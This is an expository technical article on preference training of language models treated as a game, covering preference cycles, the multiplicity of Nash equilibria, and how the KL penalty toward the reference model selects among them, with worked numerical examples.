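# How the pretrained prior decides which equilibrium preference training selects

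## Preference training as a two-player game

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and answers by drawing from that distribution. In preference training, one of the later stages of building such a model, a judge, which may be a person or another model, compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers then adjust the model so that responses like the winner become more probable.

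Since 2023, a line of research has treated preference training as a game between two players, each of whom submits a response and wins if the judge prefers it. Such a game can have more than one equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. When it does, the judge's preferences alone don't determine which one training reaches. The outcome may also depend on the model from which training started and the penalty that keeps the trained model close to it.

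### The training pipeline

The longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. The probabilities it gives to responses at the end of that stage are the pretrained prior. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train the model to imitate good responses to prompts. Preference training comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for a family of open models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. For the larger reasoning model, supervised fine-tuning used about 2.25 million examples and preference training used 200,000 pairs. Pretraining and its extensions took about 47 of the roughly 56 days on the cluster.

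The classical form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups that independently proposed learning from pairwise preferences in 2011. This approach was attractive because people can often say which of two behaviours they like better even when they cannot write a formula for what they want. For language models, people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model that scores each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the expected score. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Ettinger and colleagues used, skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the pairs. They built their pairs without human raters, taking the "preferred" response from a model with 32 billion parameters and the "rejected" one from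 a sibling with 0.6 billion.

Most of these methods include a penalty for moving away from a reference model μ, which is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. *Proximal Preference Optimization* (2026) describes that choice as typical, while *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists the pretrained base model as an alternative. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likens the fine-tuned reference to a prior distribution over plausible responses. The comparison is apt, but what the model learned in pretraining reaches preference training only after fine-tuning has modified it.

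The penalty is not universal. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it from the reinforcement learning stage that follows DPO in Olmo 3, called this common practice, and reported no resulting instability. The earlier model can still matter as the starting point for such a stage, but nothing in the objective pulls the policy back to it.

### Why a score cannot fit every judge

A reward model rests on an assumption about how scores turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which works like the Elo ratings of chess players. If r(y) is the score of response y, then

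Pr(y beats y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

If two scores are equal, each side is equally likely to win a comparison. A lead of ln 2, about 0.69, means winning two comparisons in three, and a lead twice as large means winning four in five.

A general preference model makes no such assumption. It takes both responses at once and returns the probability that the first one wins, subject only to the rule that the two players' chances add up to one. The difference shows in an example from Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, the work that introduced the game. Three raters rank three responses, A, B and C:

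| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Each rater is consistent, but a rater drawn at random prefers A to B with probability 2/3, B to C with probability 2/3, and C to A with probability 2/3. No score can match these majorities, because it would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Under Bradley-Terry, the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would each have to equal ln 2, for a total of 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, but they always add up to zero.

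A developer can still fit a reward model to these raters, but the result depends on which responses the raters saw. Munos and colleagues proved that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the data. If A, B and C appear equally often, each has an average win rate of one half, so all three get the same score. Suppose instead that a fine-tuned model wrote the responses, producing A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Against that mixture, A wins 1/2 of its comparisons, B wins 11/24 and C wins 13/24. C then gets the highest score and B the lowest, even though the raters' preferences are the same. A preference model estimates each pair separately, so with unlimited data its estimates would not depend on how often each response appeared, though with finite data they can to some extent.

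Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. The Bradley-Terry model also constrains how strong the preferences can be. If A beats B and B beats C two times in three, A must beat C four times in five, so a judge who picks A over C only 70 percent of the time violates the model without any cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues also proved that with three or more raters, whose rankings come from a standard random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. That cycle may not be among the few responses that a trained model is likely to produce. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that found cycles in actual human preference data,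 so cycles are not only a product of the random model. It is less clear how much they matter in practice. When Munos and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model on 92,820 comparisons of text summaries, the preference model agreed with held-out human ratings about 78 percent of the time and the reward model about 76 percent.

### The preference matrix and its equilibrium

To turn comparisons into a game, subtract one half from every win probability and arrange the results in a matrix P, as Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, do. The entry in row y and column y′ is Pr(y beats y′) − 1/2. For the cycle:

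| P | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | +1/6 | −1/6 |
| **B** | −1/6 | 0 | +1/6 |
| **C** | +1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |

Swapping the matrix's rows and columns flips the sign of every entry, because one response wins by the same margin the other loses by. Such a matrix is called skew-symmetric.

A policy, written π, is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A language model is therefore a policy. With many prompts the game averages over them, but one prompt is enough to show how it works. If one player submits π and the other π′, the first wins with probability 1/2 + πᵀPπ′, where the second term is the average entry of P when the row is drawn from π and the column from π′. Each player's payoff is its probability of winning, so the two payoffs add up to one and the game is constant-sum. The game's value, the payoff that each player can guarantee, is one half. Von Neumann's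 minimax theorem of 1928 shows that each player can guarantee this much, and neither can guarantee more because the opponent could submit the same policy and split the wins evenly.

An equilibrium is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Strictly speaking, it is a pair of policies, one for each player, but in a skew-symmetric game each member of the pair also forms an equilibrium with itself, so a single policy is enough to describe it. Social choice theorists call this a maximal lottery, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives "von Neumann winner" as another name.

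The cycle has exactly one equilibrium, the uniform policy. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that a policy gives to responses A, B and C. Against this policy, an opponent who always submits A has an edge of (b − c)/6, one who always submits B has (c − a)/6, and one who always submits C has (a − b)/6. At equilibrium, none of these edges can be positive, so b ≤ c ≤ a ≤ b, and all three probabilities must equal 1/3. Liu and colleagues proved that equilibrium policies mix responses exactly when no single response wins a majority against every other, as in this cycle.

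The duality gap measures how far a policy falls short of equilibrium. It is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win probability exceeds one half, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. The fine-tuned model above has probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Its best opponent always submits C and wins with probability 13/24, which exceeds one half by 1/24, so the gap is 1/12, or about 0.083. A policy that always submits A loses to C two times in three and has a gap of 1/3.

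Munos and colleagues proposed the equilibrium as the target of training. In symbols, Nash learning from human feedback looks for the policy π that attains

max over π of min over π′ of Pr(π beats π′).

Because of the inner minimum, a player is scored against its strongest opponent instead of a fixed one. A player who only learned to beat the fine-tuned model would always submit C, and would then lose two comparisons in three to B. Munos and colleagues also argued that the equilibrium suits a divided population better than the policy with the highest reward does. In a variant of the cycle, they made one group of raters slightly smaller or larger than the others. The policy with the highest reward jumped from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium probabilities shifted only in proportion to the change.

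### Adding the penalty

Munos and colleagues did not stop at the bare game. A preference model is more accurate on responses like those in its training data, and developers may want to stay close to a policy they already know to be safe. Both are reasons to charge each player for distance from the reference model. The measure of distance is the KL divergence,

KL(π‖μ) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/μ(y)),

the expected log-ratio of the two probabilities when the response comes from π. It is zero only when the policies are equal. Let μ be the fine-tuned model with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The uniform policy then has a divergence of about 0.057 from μ, and the policy that always submits A has ln 2, about 0.69. Order matters: the divergence of μ from the uniform policy is about 0.059.

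The regularization strength τ sets the price. In the penalized game, the player who submits π against π′ receives

Pr(π beats π′) − τ KL(π‖μ) + τ KL(π′‖μ),

so each player pays for their own distance and collects for the opponent's, and the payoffs still add up to one. With τ = 0.1, a player who submits the uniform policy against μ itself wins half the comparisons but receives only 0.494, and the opponent receives 0.506. The equilibrium of the original game is therefore no longer an equilibrium once the penalty is in place.

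Munos and colleagues proved that the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium for any τ above zero. To see why there can't be two, suppose π and ρ are both equilibria. No small step away from an equilibrium increases the payoff, so the rate of gain is at most zero both from π towards ρ and from ρ towards π, and so is the sum of the two rates. The preferences contribute (π − ρ)ᵀP(π − ρ) to this sum, up to sign, which is zero because P is skew-symmetric. The penalty contributes τ(KL(π‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)), which is positive unless π and ρ are the same policy. Two different policies therefore can't both be equilibria. Without the penalty, the sum is zero for any two policies, so the argument doesn't rule out multiple equilibria.

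Solving the penalized cycle numerically, with the same μ, gives these equilibria:

| τ | A | B | C | Duality gap in the original game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.086 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.005 |

At τ = 1 the result is nearly the same as the reference, with a slightly larger gap. As τ falls, C's probability rises at first, because C beats the reference's most likely response, and then all three probabilities approach 1/3. The last column shows the bias that Chen and colleagues object to in penalized methods, which is that the equilibrium of the penalized game only approximates that of the original. Munos and colleagues settled on τ = 0.008 in their summarization experiments. Such a small τ need not mean a weak penalty, because the divergence between two language models adds up over all the tokens of a response and can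 be far larger than 0.057.

The penalized game has since become the standard object of study. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) restate it in matrix form and note that Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD and several later algorithms are all designed to find its single equilibrium.

The cycle has only one equilibrium, so the policy approaches it as the penalty shrinks. Other preference matrices have many equilibria, which can arise just because a judge is indifferent between two wordings of the same answer. Chen and colleagues write that preference matrices typically have infinitely many, though the cycle is an exception. For any preference matrix, the penalized game has exactly one equilibrium at every positive τ. If the original game has several, which one does the penalty select as τ goes to zero, and how does that depend on μ?

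## When a preference game has several equilibria or near-equilibria

A policy π is an equilibrium exactly when no response has an edge against it, which means that every entry of Pπ is zero or negative. Suppose π and ρ are both equilibria, and a third policy draws its response from π with probability λ and from ρ otherwise. The edges against the third policy are λPπ + (1 − λ)Pρ. Each is an average of two numbers that are zero or negative, so the third policy is an equilibrium too. The equilibria therefore form a convex set, such as a single point, a line segment or a polygon. Such a game thus has either one equilibrium or infinitely many, as Brandl (2016) notes in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*.

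Every equilibrium policy guarantees a win rate of at least one half against any opponent. When two of them play each other, each must win at least half the time, so each wins exactly half. A two-player preference game can't have isolated equilibria with unequal payoffs, though some other kinds of game can.

### A three-response example

In a preference game with three responses, A, B and D, the judge is indifferent between A and B, prefers A to D 90 percent of the time, and prefers B to D 60 percent of the time.

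| P | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 | +0.4 |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | +0.1 |
| **D** | −0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |

If a policy submits D with probability d, an opponent who always submits A has an edge of 0.4d, and one who always submits B has an edge of 0.1d. Neither edge can be positive at equilibrium, so d must be zero. An opponent who submits D against any mixture of A and B loses more often than not. Every such mixture is therefore an equilibrium, including always A and always B.

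Suppose the reference model μ gives A and B a probability of 1/4 each and D a probability of 1/2. Its best opponent always submits A and wins 70 percent of the time, so the reference has a duality gap of 0.4. Reaching any equilibrium requires moving D's probability to A and B. The equilibrium condition doesn't determine how to split it between them, and different training procedures split it differently.

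A weakly dominates B, meaning that it does as well as B against both A and B, and better than B against D. Always submitting B is still an equilibrium, because A does better only against an opponent who submits D, and no equilibrium policy submits D.

### Where the extra equilibria come from

A tie between two responses is the simplest way for a preference game to have several equilibria. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) explains that in a game with only two responses, the equilibrium is to always submit the one the majority prefers. If preferences are split exactly 50-50, every mixture of the two is an equilibrium. In larger games, a tie between two responses doesn't necessarily create several equilibria. For example, if A and B tie but a third response, C, beats both, the only equilibrium is to always submit C.

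Paraphrases produce many ties. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) describes an approximate clone of a response as the same text with, say, one adjective replaced by a synonym. Suppose that response A in the earlier cycle of A, B and C has a paraphrase A′, and that the judge treats A and A′ alike in comparisons with B and C and is indifferent between them. B and C each keep a probability of 1/3, while A and A′ can share the remaining third in any proportion. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists as a general property that a clone only splits the probability of the original. But if the judge prefers A to A′ even slightly, the whole third goes to A, because clones divide their share according to the equilibrium of the game restricted to them.

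Samples from a single language model are likely to contain many near-clones. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses per query from each model it tested, and the responses were often similar or repetitive. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes a method that draws a set of responses from the reference model, has a preference model compare every pair, and solves the resulting game. Repetitive samples would give this game many nearly identical rows.

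A preference game with cycles can have several equilibria even when no two responses tie. In the next matrix, every preference is 60 to 40, except that G beats H 70 percent of the time.

| P | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **E** | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| **F** | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| **G** | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.2 |
| **H** | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 |

One equilibrium gives E, F and H a third each and leaves out G. Another gives E one half, leaves out F, and gives G and H a quarter each. Every mixture of these two is also an equilibrium, because the matrix is rank-deficient, meaning that its rows are not independent. G's row is F's row minus E's row, and H's row is the negative of the sum of E's and F's rows. The four probabilities therefore have to satisfy only two independent conditions and add up to one, which leaves one degree of freedom.

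Brandl used the fact that a skew-symmetric matrix always has even rank to prove that a unique equilibrium mixes an odd number of responses. If an equilibrium mixes an even number, there must therefore be infinitely many others. The example has multiple equilibria only because of a coincidence in the preference rates, and a small change leaves just one. If G beats H 71 percent of the time, the only equilibrium mixes E, G and H, while at 69 percent it mixes E, F and H.

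*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers to questions and found three-way cycles in 4.7 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5. A game with a cycle can still have only one equilibrium, as the game of A, B and C showed. It has several only if the margins satisfy an exact relation.

### Whether several equilibria are the rule or the exception

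Chen and colleagues state, without proof or citation, that preference matrices typically have infinitely many equilibria. Social choice theorists, who study these equilibria as maximal lotteries, hold the opposite. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the matrices with several maximal lotteries as negligible. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* makes this precise. If there are several equilibria, an arbitrarily small change in the voters' preferences can leave only one, and if there is only one, sufficiently small changes never produce more than one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) applies the same view to language models, treating degenerate ties as the exception.

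Brandl's proof shows that if a game has several equilibria, at least one of them leaves out a response that would do exactly as well against it as the responses it includes. Some square block of the payoff matrix with an even number of rows must then have determinant zero. This happens with probability zero when the payoffs come from a continuous distribution, so the equilibrium is almost surely unique.

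Uniqueness also holds for some matrices that are far from random. Brandl reviews earlier proofs for tournament games, in which each response either wins or loses against every other and the size of the margin is ignored, and for games in which every margin is an odd whole number. An odd number of raters with strict rankings always produces a game of the second kind, since the votes for and against a response then differ by an odd number. Liu and colleagues justified assuming no ties by pointing to an odd number of raters, but that condition also guarantees a unique equilibrium. The absence of ties alone does not, since the matrix of E, F, G and H has no ties and still has infinitely many equilibria. That matrix needs vote splits such as 6–4 and 7–3, which an odd number of raters can't produce.

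Chen and colleagues proved that a training algorithm without a penalty converges quickly if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. Brandl showed that a random matrix whose distribution favours neither side of any comparison has such an equilibrium with probability 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ when the number of responses n is odd, and probability zero when n is even. With eleven responses, that is 1 in 1,024. Chen and colleagues tested matrices with 10 and 100 responses. They built most of these by choosing one or more policies at random and then constructing a matrix in which no response has an edge against any of those policies. Because 10 and 100 are even, every matrix built this way has infinitely many equilibria.

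The assumption is also hard to defend for a language model, which gives some probability to almost any string of text. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* notes that every maximal lottery gives zero probability to a response that every rater ranks below some other response, and most possible strings surely fit that description.

The remark is therefore wrong about generic matrices. It is more plausible for the matrices that arise in preference training, because their entries are neither continuous nor independent. A judge who can answer "tie", or whose scores are rounded, produces entries of exactly one half. Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, studied such discreteness in zero-sum games with independent payoffs, where the matrix need not be skew-symmetric. For a game of any fixed size, uniqueness is certain only if no single payoff value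 has positive probability. But even with discrete payoffs, the chance of several equilibria shrinks exponentially as the game grows, provided the payoff distribution is symmetric and has finite variance. Discrete scores alone therefore don't make multiple equilibria common in large games. Paraphrases could, because they produce nearly identical rows, which almost never occur when payoffs are independent.

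### Near-ties and near-equilibria

A judge model that returns a probability with many decimals will rarely score two different texts at exactly 0.5. Its matrix will probably have a single equilibrium, but small errors in the model's estimates may determine which one. In the three-response example, if the judge prefers A to B 50.1 percent of the time, the only equilibrium is always submitting A. At 49.9 percent, it is always submitting B, even though A is still much better against D. Zhou gives a four-response game that behaves the same way. A tie produces a segment of equilibrium mixtures, and the slightest advantage for one of the tied responses reduces it to a single policy near one end.

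Human judgments are unlikely to settle preferences this fine. It takes about 10,000 comparisons of the same pair to tell a 51 percent preference from an even split with ordinary statistical confidence. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes comparing pairs of chatbots on the public site Chatbot Arena and found that closely matched pairs would need thousands of judgments. Those pairs had a median tie rate of 21.1 percent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response 68 percent of the time. Judgments of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers left them out of their tests.

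Chen and colleagues call a policy a δ-equilibrium if its duality gap is at most δ. If response a beats response b 60 percent of the time, a policy that always submits b gives its best opponent an edge of 0.1, so its gap is 0.2. If a beats b only 50.1 percent of the time, the same policy has a gap of 0.002, and no mixture of a and b has a larger gap.

Near-equilibria are much more stable than equilibria. If every win probability in a matrix changes by at most ε, any opponent's edge also changes by at most ε, so any policy's gap changes by at most 2ε. Every equilibrium of a game with exact ties therefore remains a near-equilibrium after the ties break slightly. The set of exact equilibria can shrink from a segment to a point while the set of policies with a small gap hardly changes.

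Near-ties matter more in practice than exact ones because training stops after a limited number of steps and usually includes a penalty, so a weak preference may not move the policy much. In the penalized game with two responses, the equilibrium odds of a over b are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(e/τ), where e is a's edge over b and τ is the strength of the penalty. With Munos and colleagues' τ of 0.008, an edge of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 268,000, which overrides almost any reference model. An edge of 0.001 multiplies them by only 1.13. If the reference model favours b three to one, the trained model still favours b by about 2.6 to one, even though the unique equilibrium without the penalty never uses b.

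The mixture of people who act as judges can also create near-ties. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with three language models and two groups of users. English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each 80 percent of the time. Spanish speakers have the same preferences except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which makes their preferences a cycle. If English speakers make up 51 percent of the pool, the only equilibrium always picks model 1. If they make up 49 percent, it picks models 1 and 3 about 49.5 percent of the time each and model 2 the remaining 1 percent. This two-point change in the pool moves about half of the probability, even though each policy has a gap of only about 0.012 in the other pool. Munos and colleagues' example, in which the equilibrium moved in proportion to the size of the groups, was a cycle that had no such near-tie.

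### Why the choice matters

*Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026), a study of how algorithms choose among equilibria of zero-sum games, starts from the point that equilibria with the same value can prescribe materially different behaviour. An equilibrium policy is guaranteed to win at least half the time against the strongest opponent, but equilibrium policies can differ in how often they beat weaker ones. In the three-response example, always submitting A beats D 90 percent of the time, and always submitting B beats it 60 percent of the time. Against the reference model, the two policies win 70 and 55 percent of the time. Developers commonly compare a trained model with its predecessor, and here that comparison would show a large difference between two equilibria of equal value. Leal measured such differences in small games and found them modest, so their size depends on the game.

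People who use the trained model only receive draws from its policy, so when A and B are two wordings of the same answer, the choice between them hardly affects anyone. Much of the multiplicity in real preference matrices is probably harmless in this way. But a win rate of 50 percent can also mean that half of the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B. Always submitting A, always submitting B, and mixing the two are then all equilibria, but they serve different people.

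Responses that tie overall can also differ on particular criteria. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual collection of human judgments on 2,205 pairs of responses, asked annotators about several criteria separately. In 10.2 percent of the pairs, they preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. Ties made up 13.8 percent of the judgments of overall quality, 72.4 percent of those of truthfulness and 94.6 percent of those of safety. These are individual annotators' judgments, so they don't show that a population would split evenly. But they suggest that a judge who considered only safety would leave most pairs undecided, and that training would then have to settle those pairs on some other basis.

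The judge has the least influence on prompts that are rare or absent in training. The payoff averages over prompts, so answers to a prompt with zero probability don't affect it, and every way of answering that prompt is compatible with equilibrium. Small changes to the judge's preferences can't remove this multiplicity, so the argument for generic uniqueness doesn't apply to it. Munos and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every prompt has a positive probability, but a rare prompt still has little effect on the payoff. If a prompt makes up one ten-thousandth of the training distribution, a model that loses every comparison on it but plays an equilibrium everywhere else has a duality gap of only 0.0001.

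Imagine two models, one that agrees with users only when they are right and one that always agrees. If every user in the training prompts is right, the two models give the same answers and no judge can tell them apart, but they differ when a user is wrong. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so its behaviour towards that user will depend on what it learned from the training prompts and what it had learned before preference training.

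## Which equilibrium a fixed reference model picks

As the penalty shrinks, the equilibrium of the penalized game approaches the equilibrium of the original game that is closest to the reference model μ, measured by KL(π‖μ). Chen and colleagues call this policy the KL projection of μ onto the set of equilibria. If μ is uniform, it is the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads its probability most evenly.

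### The equilibrium as a reweighted reference

Fix the opponent's policy π′ and write e(y) for the edge of response y against it, which is row y of Pπ′. The other player wants the policy π that maximizes

Σ π(y) e(y) − τ KL(π‖μ).

The best response is the policy q(y) = μ(y) exp(e(y)/τ) / Z, where μ(y) is the reference probability and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting ln μ(y) = ln q(y) − e(y)/τ + ln Z turns the objective into τ ln Z − τ KL(π‖q). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only at π = q, so q is the unique maximizer.

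At equilibrium both players submit the same policy π_τ, which must be the best response to itself:

π_τ(y) = μ(y) exp((Pπ_τ)(y)/τ) / Z.

This is a softmax with the reference probabilities as base weights. Horwitz and colleagues write the same condition using logits, the unnormalized log-probabilities that a language model computes. The equilibrium logits are the reference logits plus Pπ_τ/τ. They identify the solution as a quantal response equilibrium, an economics concept in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. With a uniform μ, these equilibria make up the logit path of classical game theory.

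For any two responses a and b, the condition gives

ln(π_τ(a)/π_τ(b)) = ln(μ(a)/μ(b)) + [(Pπ_τ)(a) − (Pπ_τ)(b)]/τ.

The trained model's log-odds are the reference model's log-odds plus a term from the judge. The reference log-odds are the pretrained log-odds plus whatever supervised fine-tuning added, so fine-tuning can cancel the pretrained prior. If the odds of a to b are 1:1000 after pretraining and 1:2 after fine-tuning, preference training starts from 1:2.

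With many prompts, the condition holds for each prompt separately. A prompt's frequency scales both the edges and the penalty, so it cancels out, and the exact solution is the same whether the prompt is rare or common. But a prompt with zero frequency has no penalty either, so the penalty doesn't determine how the model answers it.

### Why the limit is the nearest equilibrium

Write h(π) for KL(π‖μ), and assume that μ gives every response a positive probability. Let π\* be any equilibrium of the original game. Because π_τ is the best response to itself, a player who submits π\* against it can't do better:

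π\*ᵀPπ_τ − τh(π\*) ≤ π_τᵀPπ_τ − τh(π_τ).

On the right, π_τᵀPπ_τ is zero, since two copies of a policy split the wins evenly. On the left, π\*ᵀPπ_τ is at least zero, since an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. Dropping both terms and dividing by τ leaves

h(π_τ) ≤ h(π\*) for every τ > 0.

However weak the penalty, the penalized equilibrium is never farther from the reference than the nearest equilibrium of the original game is.

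It remains to show that π_τ approaches an equilibrium. Put the policy that always submits y in place of π\*. Its divergence from μ is ln(1/μ(y)), so the first inequality gives

(Pπ_τ)(y) ≤ τ ln(1/μ(y)).

As τ falls to zero, so does the right-hand side. No response then has an edge against any limit of the policies π_τ, so every such limit is an equilibrium. By the earlier inequality and the continuity of h, no other equilibrium is closer to μ. Two different equilibria can't both be closest, because any mixture of them is also an equilibrium and, by the strict convexity of h, is closer still. The only possible limit is therefore the KL projection of μ onto the set of equilibria.

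The proof is elementary and closely resembles one in linear programming. Leal's *Which Nash Equilibrium?* cites a 2018 result by Weed that as an entropy penalty on a linear program vanishes, the solution approaches the optimal solution with the highest entropy. The payoffs in a linear program are fixed, while the game's payoffs Pπ_τ change with τ. In place of optimality, the proof for the game uses the fact that an equilibrium policy never has a negative edge against any opponent.

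For a matrix game with a fixed reference and an exact solution, the projection rule is a theorem. Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, conjectures that the rule also holds for the algorithms people run in practice, some of which move the reference, and for games with several moves. Leal also connects the rule to language models. Developers usually regard the KL term as a way to keep training stable, but it also selects an equilibrium.

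If the reference is already an equilibrium, then h is zero there and the inequality implies π_τ = μ for every τ, so training against that reference would leave the policy unchanged.

### What the reference decides when responses tie

In the game of A, B and D, where A and B tie, every mixture of A and B is an equilibrium. For such a mixture, h(π) equals a constant plus KL(π‖ν), where ν is the reference restricted to A and B and rescaled to sum to 1. The nearest equilibrium is therefore ν, which keeps the reference odds of A to B. With the reference (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), the limit is (1/2, 1/2, 0), which wins 62.5 percent of comparisons against the reference. Always playing A would win 70 percent, and always playing B would win 55 percent. A reference of (0.05, 0.45, 0.5) would lead to (0.1, 0.9, 0), even though A does much better than B against D.

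At larger values of τ, A's advantage over D does have an effect. Solving the condition numerically for the first reference gives:

| τ | A | B | D | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.264 | 0.436 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.458 | 0.337 | 0.205 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.513 | 0.421 | 0.066 | 1.22 |
| 0.02 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 1.00 |

A's edge exceeds B's by 0.3 times the probability of D, so the difference matters only while the policy still submits D. As τ approaches zero, D's probability shrinks exponentially in 1/τ, so the difference goes to zero even when divided by τ.

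Paraphrases are a simpler case. If the judge treats two wordings alike in every comparison, their edges are always equal, so the odds between them stay at their reference value at every τ. A group of such wordings then behaves like a single response with their combined reference probability, however many wordings there are.

When the equilibria come from cycles instead of ties, the selected equilibrium generally doesn't keep the reference odds of individual pairs. In the game with E, F, G and H, the equilibria lie on a segment between (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3) and (1/2, 0, 1/4, 1/4). Setting the slope of h along the segment to zero shows that the nearest point to μ has the same value of π(E)²π(G)³ / (π(F)⁴π(H)) as the reference. A uniform reference leads to about (0.41, 0.18, 0.12, 0.29). A reference that gives G a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each leads to (0.47, 0.07, 0.20, 0.27). G ends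 with only 0.20 because no equilibrium gives it more than 0.25, and the reference doesn't change the set of equilibria.

### How strong a preference it takes to override the reference

Suppose a prompt has only two responses, and the judge prefers a to b 60 percent of the time. The difference between their edges is then 0.1 whatever the policy is, so training raises the log-odds of a over b by 0.1/τ. If the reference odds favor b by 1000 to 1, training makes a the more likely response only when this increase exceeds ln 1000, or about 6.9, which requires τ below about 0.0145.

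Munos and colleagues tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 before settling on 0.008. With these reference odds, a would end with a probability of 13 percent at τ = 0.02 and 99.6 percent at τ = 0.008. So the choice of τ within an ordinary hyperparameter search can determine whether the trained policy mostly follows the reference or the judge.

More generally, if the reference model gives b R times the probability of a, b stays ahead as long as a's edge over b is smaller than τ ln R. At τ = 0.008, this threshold is about 0.018 for R = 10 and 0.055 for R = 1000. With R = 1000, b therefore stays ahead unless judges prefer a more than about 55.5 percent of the time.

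A ratio of 1000 to one is not extreme for whole responses, because a language model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities. If two 100-token responses differ by an average of 0.2 in log-probability per token, they differ by 20 in total. The threshold at τ = 0.008 is then 0.16, or a preference of 66 percent. But any single text is improbable, and the comparison that usually matters is between two kinds of answer, each with many wordings. The total probabilities of the two kinds may be much closer than the probabilities of two individual texts.

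The size of these numbers also limits what the convergence bound guarantees. If ln(1/μ(y)) is 100 and τ is 0.008, the bound limits y's edge to at most 0.8, which adds no information because no edge can exceed 0.5. A very good answer can stay practically absent from the trained model if the reference gives that whole kind of answer a small enough probability.

### Near-ties and the order of the limits

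The projection theorem matters only when a game has more than one equilibrium, which is rare because exact ties are rare. If there is only one equilibrium, the penalized policy approaches it as τ goes to zero, whichever full-support reference is used. In practice τ stays above zero, so the reference still affects the policy.

Let g be a's edge over b, and suppose the reference favours b three to one. The trained odds of a to b are exp(g/τ)/3, so they depend only on the ratio g/τ. The probability of a stays close to its reference value of 25 percent when g is much smaller than τ. It rises to 48 percent when g equals τ, 87 percent when g is 3τ, and 99.99 percent when g is 10τ.

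The order of the two limits therefore matters. If g goes to zero at a fixed τ, the policy returns to the reference odds, and reducing τ afterwards leaves it there. If τ goes to zero first, the policy always submits a, and reducing g afterwards doesn't change that. If both shrink in a constant ratio, the limit can be any mixture of a and b. A preference of 50.1 percent thus counts as a tie at τ = 0.008 but as decisive at τ = 0.0001.

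A small τ also magnifies errors in the judge model. At τ = 0.008, an error of 0.01 in the estimated preference moves the log-odds by 1.25, which multiplies the odds by about 3.5. This is just enough to reverse a reference that favours b three to one. When τ is this small, an apparent preference between two similar responses may be an estimation error.

### Reward-based training as a special case

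The classical form of reinforcement learning from human feedback has no opponent. The model maximizes its expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from μ, and the solution is

π(y) = μ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The same proof works with a fixed reward r in place of Pπ_τ. As β falls to zero, the policy approaches the reference model restricted to the responses with the highest reward. At every β, responses with equal rewards keep exactly the same odds relative to each other as under the reference model.

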